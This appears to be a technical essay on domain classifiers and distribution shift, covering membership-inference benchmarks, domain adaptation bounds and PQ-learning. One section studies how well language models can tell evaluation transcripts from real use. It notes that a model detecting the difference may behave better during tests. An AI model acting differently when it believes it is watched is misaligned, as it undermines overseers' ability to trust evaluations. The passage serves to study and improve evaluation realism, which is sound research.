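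In *Classification of Stress via Ambulatory ECG and GSR Data*, Dair, Saad and colleagues (2022) describe a case where such a check would have been a useful warning. They entered a competition to detect stress from wearable sensors worn by 45 people. Their best model was 90.77% accurate on a random fifth of the training data, but the same approach was only 55.78% accurate on the competition's test data. To find out why, they trained classifiers to tell training data from test data, and the best was 99% accurate. Always answering "training" would have been about 68% accurate, judging by the sizes of the two sets. They used the result to explain the failure but did not choose a new validation set, which is the other half of adversarial validation.

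The 99% may exaggerate the shift. Dair and colleagues shuffled the data before splitting it, and the features came from five-minute windows that overlapped by four minutes, so a classifier could have recognized people or even stretches of the same recording. The same leak could have inflated the 90.77%. The classifier may also have used missing data, since the standard heart features were missing from 11.75% of the training minutes and 5% of the test minutes. Splitting by person and retraining without the pattern of missing values would have shown how much of the separation came from the measurements themselves.

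### Membership-inference benchmarks

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers use these attacks to study privacy, detect copyrighted material and check whether a model was trained on the material used to test it. Most attacks query the model and look for signs that it was trained on the text, such as unusually high probabilities for the text's least likely words. To measure an attack's success, researchers need texts from the training data, called members, and texts from outside it, called non-members. Both groups should come from the same distribution, so that they can be told apart only by using the model.

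Developers rarely publish a matching set of non-members, so researchers assembled their own after the models' release. WikiMIA, for example, takes members from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and non-members from pages on events after the start of 2023. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested eight such datasets with "blind" methods, which never query a model. These methods are domain classifiers that use the members as the source sample and the non-members as the target sample. The table compares them with the best published attacks. The detection rate is the share of members a method identifies when it wrongly flags the stated share of non-members as members.

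| Dataset | Measure | Best attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Detection rate, 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers and one later month | Detection rate, 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, two adjacent months | Detection rate, 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
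| LAION-MI (image captions) | Detection rate, 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Detection rate, 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The methods were simple. On WikiMIA, checking whether a text mentions any date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. A classifier based on word counts reached 94.7%. For arXiv, Das and colleagues classed a paper as a member if everything it cited predated 2022.

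Some of the margins in the table are tiny, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild several datasets that weren't public. Their argument doesn't depend on beating the attacks, though. If a method that never queries the model scores well above chance, a similar score for an attack can't establish that the attack got any information from the model.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reached the same conclusion independently. They trained a random forest on word counts and listed the words that contributed most to its decisions:

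| Dataset | AUC without the model | Some of the most predictive words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, longer excerpts | 0.994 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA | 0.937 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Gutenberg, whole books | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook, online |
| Gutenberg, middle 80% of each book | 0.889 | colored, mediæval |
| arXiv papers | 0.690 | 2007, 2010, prove |
| ArXivMIA (abstracts) | 0.596 | training, github |
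| StackMIA (questions and answers) | 0.612 | magnetic, people, surface |

The Gutenberg books show why one round of cleaning may not be enough. The dataset's creators had matched the original publication dates, but members and non-members were added to the online library at different times, and the library's standard introductory text changed in between. For example, the ending of links to web versions changed from ".htm" to ".html". When Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of each book, the AUC fell only to 0.889, because the books' vocabulary also differed. Das and colleagues' detection rate similarly fell from 55.1% to 16.6% when they used only the text of the books.

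They also checked whether their BookMIA classifier was only recognizing authors. When no author appeared in both the training and held-out parts, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803. Recognizing books or authors explains some of the original score, but most of the separation remains.

LAION-MI's creators chose captions that were hard to tell apart on average, but a few were still easy to identify. The creators machine-translated the non-member captions into English, and the translations lacked certain characters, such as a special kind of space, that occur in a few original captions. A difference this rare could easily leave the AUC close to 0.5.

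These results leave open whether the attacks extract anything from the models. Testing that requires members and non-members from a random split, which exists for the Pile, a public training dataset. Meeus and colleagues ran eleven variants of published attacks on the Pythia 6.9B model, using six kinds of text from the Pile, and found AUCs between 0.468 and 0.539. One of the attacks, Min-K%, had originally scored 0.74 on WikiMIA, but with a different model, so the benchmark may not explain the whole drop.

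### What later benchmarks changed

Even with a random split, a non-member may closely resemble a text the model was trained on, because web texts are full of copies. Removing such non-members can create a new shift. For code from GitHub, the word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.507 on the random split, 0.679 after moderate filtering and 0.860 after strict filtering. The remaining non-members are unusually original, while the members were not filtered. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it.

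Wang and colleagues' own benchmark uses models whose developers published intermediate versions and the order of the training data. Texts used before a chosen point in training are members, and those used after it are non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups have the same distribution. Blind classifiers achieved AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505, with a standard error of 0.013. None of the six attacks scored significantly above 0.5 on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. With that standard error, an AUC would have to reach about 0.52 to be significant, so slight leakage could have gone undetected. Wang and colleagues also cite newer attacks that succeed by training many comparison models, which they lacked the resources to test.

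*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses members that match the non-members in length and word frequencies and, where possible, in date and quality. Word-count classifiers scored within 0.02 of 0.5 in all nine kinds of text. The best attack that needs no labelled examples averaged 0.68. The more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on curated mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. The attacks do seem to detect some of the models' training data, but mostly the mathematics problems. The blind check is weaker than the one in *CheckMIABench*, which included features from a language model, because *OLMo-Detect* had already matched the members to the non-members on word frequencies.

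They also built a version without the matching, and the attacks' AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On one collection of web mathematics, the resulting shift raised the AUC by 0.29 for an attack based on the model's average loss, but lowered it by 0.31 for one that also considers how compressible the text is. A shifted benchmark can therefore make an attack look less effective than it is, as well as more.

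Some researchers still use the old datasets. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), for example, includes WikiMIA because few benchmarks work for OpenAI's closed models. It warns that a newer version, WikiMIA-24, only moves the date boundary and so probably has the same flaw.

### Telling evaluations from real use

Developers test language models before release to predict how the models will behave in use. If a classifier can easily tell the test conversations from real ones, the tests may not be representative, and a model that detects the difference may behave better during tests.

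In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve language models could tell 413 transcripts from evaluations apart from 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, rather than training a domain classifier, and used the share of answers pointing to an evaluation as the transcript's score. For each model, they chose the questions that worked best on a fifth of the data. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families, so later releases may do better.

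Part of that separation comes from the mix of chats and coding sessions, not from how realistic the transcripts are. Chats make up 76% of the evaluation transcripts but only 56% of those from real use, so labeling every chat an evaluation would give an AUC of 0.60. Scoring chats and coding sessions separately would remove this effect.

Li and colleagues identified another confound, the model that wrote the transcript. They had six models produce transcripts based on real conversations and then judge one another's. All six judges rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Having another model rewrite up to the last nine messages hardly reduced this effect. If the evaluation transcripts come from one model and the real ones from another, a judge may tell them apart partly by recognizing the writer.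 Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the judge, and offer a statistical correction for when there aren't enough.

Another measure is the realism win rate. A judge sees one test transcript and one real transcript and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript. If the judge ranks transcripts by a consistent score, the win rate is one minus the AUC, so 50% means the judge can't tell test transcripts from real ones.

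The choice of real transcripts also matters. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes tests that continue real sessions, and compares each continuation's win rate with that of the session it came from. Ten of its 30 reference sessions contain misbehaviour, so that a judge can't identify a test by misbehaviour alone. But its 90 tests start from only ten sessions, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent tests would. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) draws its 20 reference transcripts at random from about 3,000 coding sessions, but all of them came from four research fellows. A judge could find a test unrealistic simply because it doesn't resemble how those four people work.

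## What the domain classifier's error says about the model's error

A domain classifier's error shows how different the source and target inputs are, but a developer usually wants to know how often the task model will be wrong on the target inputs. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) gave the first bound that connects the two, and *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gave the standard version. Under this bound, the model's target error is at most the sum of three terms. The first is its source error, and the second is a measure of the difference between the inputs, which a domain classifier helps to estimate. The third depends on the labels, so it cannot be estimated from unlabelled inputs.

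### Why total variation is not enough

Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the probabilities that a task model h gives the wrong label to a source input and to a target input. If the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, the model errs on the same set of inputs in both cases. The probability of that set changes by at most the total variation distance, so

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + TV(P, Q).

If the relation between inputs and labels also changes, the bound needs another term for that change.

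This bound is simple, but nobody can estimate it from samples of continuous data. If we draw two samples of 1,000 readings each from the same continuous distribution, no value appears twice, so the set of values in the second sample contains all of that sample and none of the first. The total variation distance between the two samples is therefore 1, even though P = Q, and it would still be 1 with a million readings.

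Total variation is also too strict, as the earlier example of a difference in the ninth decimal place showed. Two models that each predict 1 above some threshold disagree only on the interval between their thresholds, and the difference in the ninth decimal place changes the probability of any interval by at most about a billionth.

### The H-divergence

Both problems disappear if the comparison uses only sets that a limited class of classifiers can pick out. Let H be such a class, for example all linear classifiers. The H-divergence is

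d_H(P, Q) = 2 × max over h in H of |P(h = 1) − Q(h = 1)|.

It ranges from 0 to 2. It equals twice the total variation distance if H contains every possible classifier, and is always 0 if H contains only the two classifiers that ignore their input. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) and some other papers leave out the factor of 2, so values from different papers may be on different scales.

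A domain classifier estimates this quantity. Suppose it labels the inputs in a set A "target", and its error on two samples of equal size is err. The earlier formula for accuracy then gives Q̂(A) − P̂(A) = 1 − 2 err, where P̂ and Q̂ are shares of the samples. The largest difference therefore belongs to the classifier with the smallest error, and the divergence between the samples is

d̂_H = 2(1 − 2 err), for the best domain classifier in H.

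This requires that H also contain the opposite of each of its classifiers, so that the sign of the difference doesn't matter. A domain classifier that does no better than chance gives 0, and one that separates the inputs perfectly gives 2. In the running example, the best classifier is wrong 30.9% of the time, which gives 0.766, twice the total variation distance of 0.383.

The formula uses the lowest error any classifier in H reaches on the samples themselves, so overfitting raises the estimate, often to its maximum of 2 for a linear classifier with more features than examples. Using held-out error removes this upward bias but introduces a downward one, because the trained classifier is rarely the best in H.

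Ben-David and colleagues use the VC dimension of H to bound the effect of overfitting. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. It is 1 for classifiers that predict 1 above a threshold and 1,601 for linear classifiers with 1,600 features. If the VC dimension is finite, the estimate approaches the true divergence as the samples grow, whatever P and Q are.

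### From a difference in inputs to a difference in error

Two more definitions lead to the bound. The first measures how much the shift can change the rate at which two models disagree. For every pair of classifiers h and h′ in H, take the set of inputs to which they give different labels. The HΔH-divergence compares the probabilities of these sets:

d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 × max over h, h′ in H of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|.

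The second is the joint error λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where h* is the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source and target error. A small λ means that some classifier in H does well on both distributions, even if nobody has found it.

Now write ε_S(h, h*) for the probability that h and h* disagree on a source input, and ε_T(h, h*) for the same probability on a target input. The proof takes four steps:

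1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*). If h is wrong about an input, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree.
2. ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q). The inputs on which h and h* disagree form one of the sets in the definition of the HΔH-divergence, so the probability of that set changes by at most half the divergence.
3. ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). With two possible labels, whenever two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong.
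4. Combining the three lines leaves ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) on the right, which is λ.

The result is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

The bound holds for every classifier in H, including one the developer chose after seeing the source labels. It doesn't assume covariate shift, because λ accounts for any change in the relation between inputs and labels.

### The mistake in the first proof

The 2006 proof used d_H in the second step, where the corrected proof uses ½ d_HΔH. In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues pointed out the mistake and corrected it. The set on which two classifiers disagree is usually not one that any single classifier in H picks out, so d_H doesn't limit how much its probability changes.

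For example, suppose a model must tell cows from camels, and H contains only four classifiers: one that classifies by the animal, one that classifies by the background, and the opposite of each. In the source photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. In the target photographs, each animal is equally likely to stand on either. In both samples, half the animals are cows and half the backgrounds are grass.

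A model that uses only the background makes no errors on the source and is wrong half the time on the target. λ is 0 because the classifier that uses the animal is always right. The H-divergence is also 0, because each of the four classifiers gives each answer half the time on both samples. The 2006 bound would therefore put the target error at 0, but it is 0.5. The bound is correct with the HΔH-divergence. The animal and background classifiers never disagree on the source but disagree on half the target photographs, so ½ d_HΔH is 0.5, which equals the target error.

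In the example, a domain classifier that can use only the animal or only the background does no better than chance, while one that checks whether the two match is right 75% of the time. To estimate the HΔH-divergence, the domain classifier has to be more flexible than the task model, because it has to represent the disagreements between two task models. For linear task models, these disagreements correspond to a small network with two hidden units.

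### The same shift with different consequences

In the running example, the source readings follow N(0,1) and the target readings follow N(1,1). Let H contain the classifiers that predict 1 above some threshold, and let the task model use a threshold of 0. Two such classifiers disagree on the interval between their thresholds. The interval from 0.5 upward has the largest difference in probability between P and Q, so ½ d_HΔH is 0.383, the same as the total variation distance.

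Suppose first that the sensor is accurate and the readings really have risen by one unit. If the correct label is 1 for every reading above 0, the model is always right, before and after the shift.

Now suppose the correct label is 1 only between 0 and 2. The model is wrong about all readings above 2, which make up 2.3% of the source readings but 15.9% of the target readings. No other threshold does better on either distribution, so λ is the sum of these two errors, 0.181.

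In a third case, the sensor has begun to read one unit too high. The inputs look exactly as before, but the correct label is now 1 for readings between 1 and 3. The model's target error is 36.4%.

The last case is the opposite extreme, in which the inputs don't change at all but every label flips:

| Case | Source error | ½ d_HΔH | λ | Bound | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings rise, label 1 above 0 | 0 | 0.383 | 0 | 0.383 | 0 |
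| Readings rise, label 1 from 0 to 2 | 0.023 | 0.383 | 0.181 | 0.587 | 0.159 |
| Faulty sensor, label 1 from 0 to 2 before and 1 to 3 after | 0.023 | 0.383 | 0.387 | 0.793 | 0.364 |
| Same inputs, labels flipped | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A domain classifier would give the same result in the first three cases, although the model's target error ranges from 0 to 36.4%. In the last case the classifier would detect no shift, although the model would always be wrong.

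The second row also shows how loose the bound can be. The task model is h* itself, so the two can't disagree under any shift. The bound still adds the full 0.383 because it allows for the worst pair of classifiers in H. An analyst who knew that the relation between readings and labels had not changed could use the total variation bound instead, which gives 0.023 + 0.383 = 0.406.

With flipped labels, the source data contains everything needed to predict the target perfectly. Blitzer and colleagues note that source labels can still be useful when λ is large. But a classifier trained on them in the usual way will fail on the target, and without target labels, nobody would know to reverse its answers.

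### Whether anyone can compute the bound

The source error is easy to estimate. The other two terms are not.

If the upper bound is small, the target error must be small, but a large bound doesn't show that the model is failing, as the first row of the table illustrates. The bound is only reliable if the divergence isn't underestimated, and unless a trained domain classifier overfits, underestimating the divergence is the only error it can make. The classifier may not be the best in H, and finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general. Even the best one would give d_H, while the bound needs the HΔH-divergence, which for linear classifiers is at least as large. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they use a lower bound where the theorem requires an upper one. A domain classifier that stays near chance therefore doesn't guarantee that the task model is safe,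 even if λ is small.

The finite samples add a further term. With m′ unlabelled inputs from each distribution, VC dimension d and an allowed failure probability δ, the 2010 bound adds

4 √( [2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)] / m′ ).

For a linear classifier with d = 1,601, 5,000 inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.05, this term is about 9.7. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 98 million inputs from each distribution. Even for thresholds on a single reading, where d = 1, the term is 0.27 with 5,000 inputs from each. These figures allow for the least favourable distributions, and the estimate's error is usually far smaller in practice.

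Estimating the joint error λ requires target labels. If a developer has some, it is simpler to measure the task model's target error directly. With 200 randomly chosen labelled target inputs, the standard error of that measurement is at most about 3.5 percentage points.

The source data also can't reveal a large λ. In ordinary learning, if no classifier in H fits the task, the training error is high and the developer notices. Ben-David and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that the developer loses this warning when the distribution changes, because a classifier can fit the source perfectly and still be far from the right labels on the target. They argued that such cases don't arise in realistic problems when H is rich enough, but this is an assumption about the task that a domain classifier can't test. The assumption remains common. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) notes that many theoretical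 guarantees for domain adaptation include λ.

### What the experiments found

The numerical bound was useless at these sample sizes, but its terms might still predict which models do well. The 2006 experiment tested this on part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, verb and so on. The tagger learned from 100 labelled sentences of the *Wall Street Journal* and then tagged biomedical abstracts. Ben-David and colleagues estimated the divergence by training a linear domain classifier on 500,000 unlabelled words from each domain. They called the result the A-distance, which is Kifer and colleagues' name for the same measure over any family A of sets.

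They compared three representations of the words. The first used all 3 million original features, and the second projected those features at random onto 200 dimensions. The third, structural correspondence learning, also used 200 dimensions but chose them from the data. It picks "pivot" features that are frequent in both domains and describes the other features by how often they occur with the pivots, so words that play the same role in the two domains get similar descriptions.

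| Representation | Training loss on source | A-distance | Domain classifier accuracy it implies | Tagging error on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 94.9% | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 55.3% | 21.6% |

The domain classifier's accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to the tagger's error, because it was almost the same for the two smaller representations even though one had more than twice the tagging error of the other. The training loss shows that the random projection made the domains harder to distinguish by discarding information the tagger needed. The paper states that the random projection gave a much lower error than the full feature set, but its table shows the opposite.

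The representation with the lowest tagging error had both a low distance and a fairly low training loss, as the theory suggests. Three representations on one pair of domains are too few to show how well the two terms predict error in general.

In the second experiment, a linear model classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The target was clothing reviews, and the sources were reviews of other products. Each type of product had 1,600 labelled reviews and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled ones. The features were the 1,600 most frequent words and two-word phrases. Blitzer and colleagues measured distance as one minus the domain classifier's average hinge loss, a training loss that also penalizes correct answers close to the boundary. A distance of 0 means the domains are indistinguishable, and 1 means they are perfectly separated with a margin.

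The distance from clothing was 0.78 for books, 0.715 for DVDs, 0.447 for electronics and 0.336 for kitchen appliances. Models trained on the more distant sources made more errors on clothing reviews. Here a domain classifier helped predict the task model's error, probably because λ was small. A model can use one set of words, such as "excellent" and "waste", to judge reviews of most products, so the main risk is that it never learned the words that matter for clothing. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible for this reason. With only one target and four sources, the result supports using distance to rank these sources by error, but not to calculate the error itself.

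They also asked when source data stops being useful to a developer who has some target labels. The developer can train on a weighted average of the two errors, with weight α on the target and 1 − α on the source. More source data reduces random variation but adds a bias that depends on the distance between the domains. If A is that distance plus λ, the bound implies that once the number of labelled target examples reaches d/A², the best choice is α = 1, which ignores the source altogether. Treating λ as zero gives:

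| Source | Distance from clothing | Labelled clothing reviews beyond which the source is no help |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.780 | about 2,630 |
| DVDs | 0.715 | about 3,130 |
| Electronics | 0.447 | about 8,010 |
| Kitchen appliances | 0.336 | about 14,180 |

The formula drops some constants, so the exact numbers are only illustrative, but the measured errors showed the same pattern. With enough labelled clothing reviews, adding DVD reviews did not help, no matter how many, and the value of α that minimized the approximate bound also gave a low error on clothing reviews.

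### Discrepancy distance

The HΔH-divergence applies only to labels that are right or wrong. A model that predicts a price or a temperature can be slightly wrong, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that a general theory should allow for other loss functions. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replaced disagreement with an arbitrary loss L:

disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of |E_P[L(h(x), h′(x))] − E_Q[L(h(x), h′(x))]|.

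When the loss is 1 for different labels and 0 for equal ones, the discrepancy is ½ d_HΔH. For other losses, it can differ greatly from what a domain classifier measures. One example is a set of models that predict wx, with w between −1 and 1, under squared loss. The loss between two such models is (w − w′)²x², so the discrepancy depends only on how much the average of x² changes. If the distribution of x shifts from N(−1,1) to N(1,1), that average stays at 2 and the discrepancy is 0, although a domain classifier could be right 84% of the time. If it shifts from N(0,1) to N(1,1), which is harder for a domain classifier to detect, the average rises from 1 to 2 and the discrepancy is 4.

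Mansour and colleagues also proved a different bound. Let h_S and h_T be the classifiers in H with the lowest source and target error. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T) + ε_S(h, h_S) + disc(P, Q) + ε_S(h_S, h_T).

For example, suppose that nothing has changed and the developer is using the best classifier in H, which is wrong 10% of the time. Because λ adds up two errors, it is 0.2. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is then 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3, three times the true error, while the new bound is 0.1. In the second row of the earlier table, the new bound is 0.542 and the older one is 0.587. Neither bound is always smaller, and both contain terms that require target labels. Mohri's lecture slides *Domain Adaptation* tighten the newer bound by allowing any two reference classifiers from H in place of h_S and h_T.

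All these measures work less well with flexible models. A deep network can represent so many functions that some pair of them will probably agree on nearly every source input and disagree on nearly every target input. The maximum over all pairs is then close to its limit even when the shift doesn't increase the task model's error. Lee, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Discrepancy Measure Using Complex Models in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that such measures become less informative for deep networks and that estimates of them become unreliable.

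One remedy is to consider fewer pairs. Source-guided discrepancy, which Lee and colleagues credit to Kuroki and colleagues, fixes one member of the pair as h_S and searches only for the other. In the running example, with a threshold of 0 as h_S, this lowers the divergence term from 0.383 to 0.341.

Lee and colleagues go further and drop the search. They choose two classifiers, such as one trained on the source labels alone and one also trained on the unlabelled target inputs, and measure how often the two disagree on the target. With 5,000 target inputs and δ = 0.05, the sampling error of this rate is at most 0.019, compared with the 9.7 above. However, the bound now includes the distance between the second classifier and the best one for the target, and measuring that distance again requires target labels. Other detectors keep the search but require both classifiers to fit the source labels,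 which limits it to disagreements that could be harmful.

### What no method can guarantee without target labels

The bounds describe the case where a developer trains on the source and uses the target inputs only to judge the result. Another method might also use the target inputs to choose a better model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that, even under covariate shift, no such method can succeed in general without both a small divergence and a small λ.

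A small divergence isn't enough to guarantee a low target error. In a simplified version of an example from the impossibility paper, 100 equally spaced points on a line are numbered in order. The odd-numbered points are the source inputs, all labeled 0, and the even-numbered points are the target inputs, all labeled 1. Covariate shift holds because no point changes its label. Any interval contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other, so for threshold classifiers ½ d_HΔH is only 0.02. But a model that predicts 0 everywhere is always right on the source and always wrong on the target, and λ for thresholds is at least 0.98. A domain classifier that could tell odd points from even ones would separate the samples perfectly, so the divergence is small partly because of the choice of H.

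A small λ isn't enough either. Suppose all source readings are below 0 and have the label 0, while all target readings are above 1 and have either all the label 1 or all the label 0. In both cases some threshold classifier makes no errors on either distribution, so λ is 0. A learning method receives the same labelled source readings and unlabelled target readings in both cases, so it can't distinguish the cases. Its target errors in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one of them it must be wrong at least half the time.

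A domain classifier would separate these samples perfectly. Its alarm would be justified, because we can't infer anything about labels in the target region from the source labels without a further assumption. But it would raise the same alarm if a model that always predicts 0 remained accurate on the target data.

The bound shows that ordinary training on the source is enough when the divergence and λ are both small. Mansour and colleagues proposed reweighting the source examples to resemble the target sample, as a way to reduce the discrepancy. Ben-David and colleagues found pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where this reweighting greatly improves the model in one task and ruins it in the other.

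In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner showed that the total number of examples needed for domain adaptation grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the learner needs no more source labels than in ordinary learning.

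### Training features to defeat a domain classifier

The bound suggests a way to adapt a model as well as judge it. If the model mapped source and target inputs to features with the same distribution, the divergence between the features would be zero. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) developed a training method from this idea.

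The network has three parts. The first turns each input into features, the second predicts the task label from the features, and the third is a domain classifier that uses the same features to predict whether the input came from the source or the target. The domain classifier learns to make its own loss as small as possible. The other two parts learn to minimize

label loss on source inputs − μ × domain classifier's loss,

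where μ sets the balance between the two aims. The features therefore have to help the label predictor while making the domain classifier fail. Training needs source labels and unlabelled target inputs, but no target labels.

This reduces the two terms of the bound that the developer can measure. It does nothing to control λ, which now depends on the learned features. Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which reducing the first two terms does all its damage through the third:

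- The source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with the label 1 above −½.
- The target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with the label 1 below 1½.
- A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either.

Now suppose the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. It doesn't need to be told which domain an input came from, because it can check whether the input is above 0. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can beat chance. But the source label is 1 in the upper half of that range, and the target label is 1 in the lower half. Every prediction from these features is therefore right for one domain and wrong for the other, so any classifier's source and target error rates add up to 1, and a model with no source errors is wrong on every target input.

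If H consists of classifiers that predict 1 on an interval, the bound for a model with no source errors is 1 both before and after the change. The training lowers ½ d_HΔH from 1 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1. The developer can estimate the divergence, but estimating λ requires target labels.

The problem also arises outside such constructions. Suppose half the source inputs but 90% of the target inputs have the label 1. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the model predicts 1 equally often in both. A model with no source errors predicts 1 half the time, so it must be wrong on at least 40% of the target inputs. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general lower limit on the target error of such a model, equal to half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two label distributions. Here that limit is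 only about 0.07, with the divergence measured in bits, which is much lower than the 40% found by counting.

These examples don't show that domain-adversarial training usually fails. Zhao and colleagues list successful applications and one reported failure, in which a digit recognizer did not adapt from MNIST to photographs of house numbers. Removing a scanner's calibration marks from the features may help if the marks have nothing to do with the disease. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives this motive for the method, as high-dimensional inputs often contain information that identifies the domain but is irrelevant to the label. But the method has no target labels, so it can't separate this information from information that the task needs on the target.

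A developer who monitors a model trained this way should run the domain classifier on the original inputs, or on features from another network. On the model's own features, a result near chance may only mean that the training worked.

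## Training classifiers to disagree on the target sample

The HΔH-divergence takes the worst case over all pairs of classifiers in H, including pairs that no developer would use because they label most source inputs wrongly. A narrower search is for a classifier that fits the source labels about as well as the task model h but disagrees with h on as many target inputs as possible.

Suppose the search finds a classifier c that agrees with h on every source input but disagrees with it on 30% of the target inputs. With two possible labels, either h or c is wrong about each of those inputs, so their target errors add up to at least 30%. The source labels can't show which is wrong. If the search finds no such classifier, all the classifiers in H that fit the source give nearly the same answers on the target, and h can be badly wrong only if all of them are.

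Together, h and c also define a domain classifier, which labels an input "target" if they disagree on it. Here it correctly labels every source input and 30% of the target inputs, so its accuracy on balanced samples is 65%. It belongs to the class of classifiers used to define the HΔH-divergence because it marks where two members of H disagree. An ordinary domain classifier can use any difference between the samples, but this one can use only differences that allow two classifiers to fit the source labels and still disagree on target inputs.

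In the running example, the best domain classifier is right 69.1% of the time. Suppose the task model predicts 1 above a threshold of 0 and gets every source label right. Among 1,000 source readings, the nearest on either side of 0 are typically about 0.005 apart, and any other threshold that fits the labels must lie between them. Moving the threshold within that gap changes the prediction for only about 0.1% of the target readings.

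However, the answer depends on H. If H also contains classifiers that predict 1 on an interval, the upper end of the interval could lie anywhere above the largest source reading, which is typically about 3.2. About 1.4% of the target readings exceed 3.2. If the target readings had risen by five units instead of one, 96% of them would exceed it.

### PQ-learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this search into a learning method that abstains on the disputed inputs. They call the problem PQ-learning, after the two distributions. The learner receives n labelled source inputs and n unlabelled target inputs. It returns a classifier h and a region R, uses h inside R, and rejects every input outside it. For any P, any Q and any true labelling function f in H, the sum

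P(x is outside R) + Q(x is in R and h(x) ≠ f(x))

must be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first term counts rejected source inputs because no method can guarantee that few target inputs will be rejected. If the source and target distributions don't overlap, rejecting the whole target sample may be the only safe choice. The share of target inputs rejected is at most the share of source inputs rejected plus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

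Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h on the labelled source inputs.
2. Let R contain every input on which h agrees with all the classifiers found so far. At the start, R contains everything.
3. Find the classifier c in H with the highest score, where the score is the share of target inputs that lie in R and on which c contradicts h, minus n + 1 times the share of source inputs on which c contradicts h.
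4. If the score is at most ε, stop and return h and R. Otherwise, add c to the list and go back to step 2.

Because of the weight n + 1, the penalty for a single disagreement on the source exceeds the gain from disagreeing on the entire target sample, so the chosen c agrees with h on every source input.

Step 3 needs only an ordinary training routine. The developer builds an artificial dataset by copying each source input n + 1 times with the label h gives it and adding each target input in R once with the opposite of h's label. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset has the highest score. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so the algorithm needs at most 1/ε rounds.

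Few target errors remain in R when the algorithm stops. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the target inputs, all of them in R, the true function f would contradict h on those inputs. Since f is in H and agrees with h on every source input, its score would be above ε and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also keeps every source input it trained on, so if H has a finite VC dimension d and n is large, it will reject few new source inputs.

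The exact guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, h rejects at most a share ε* of source inputs and makes errors on at most 2ε* of target inputs, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

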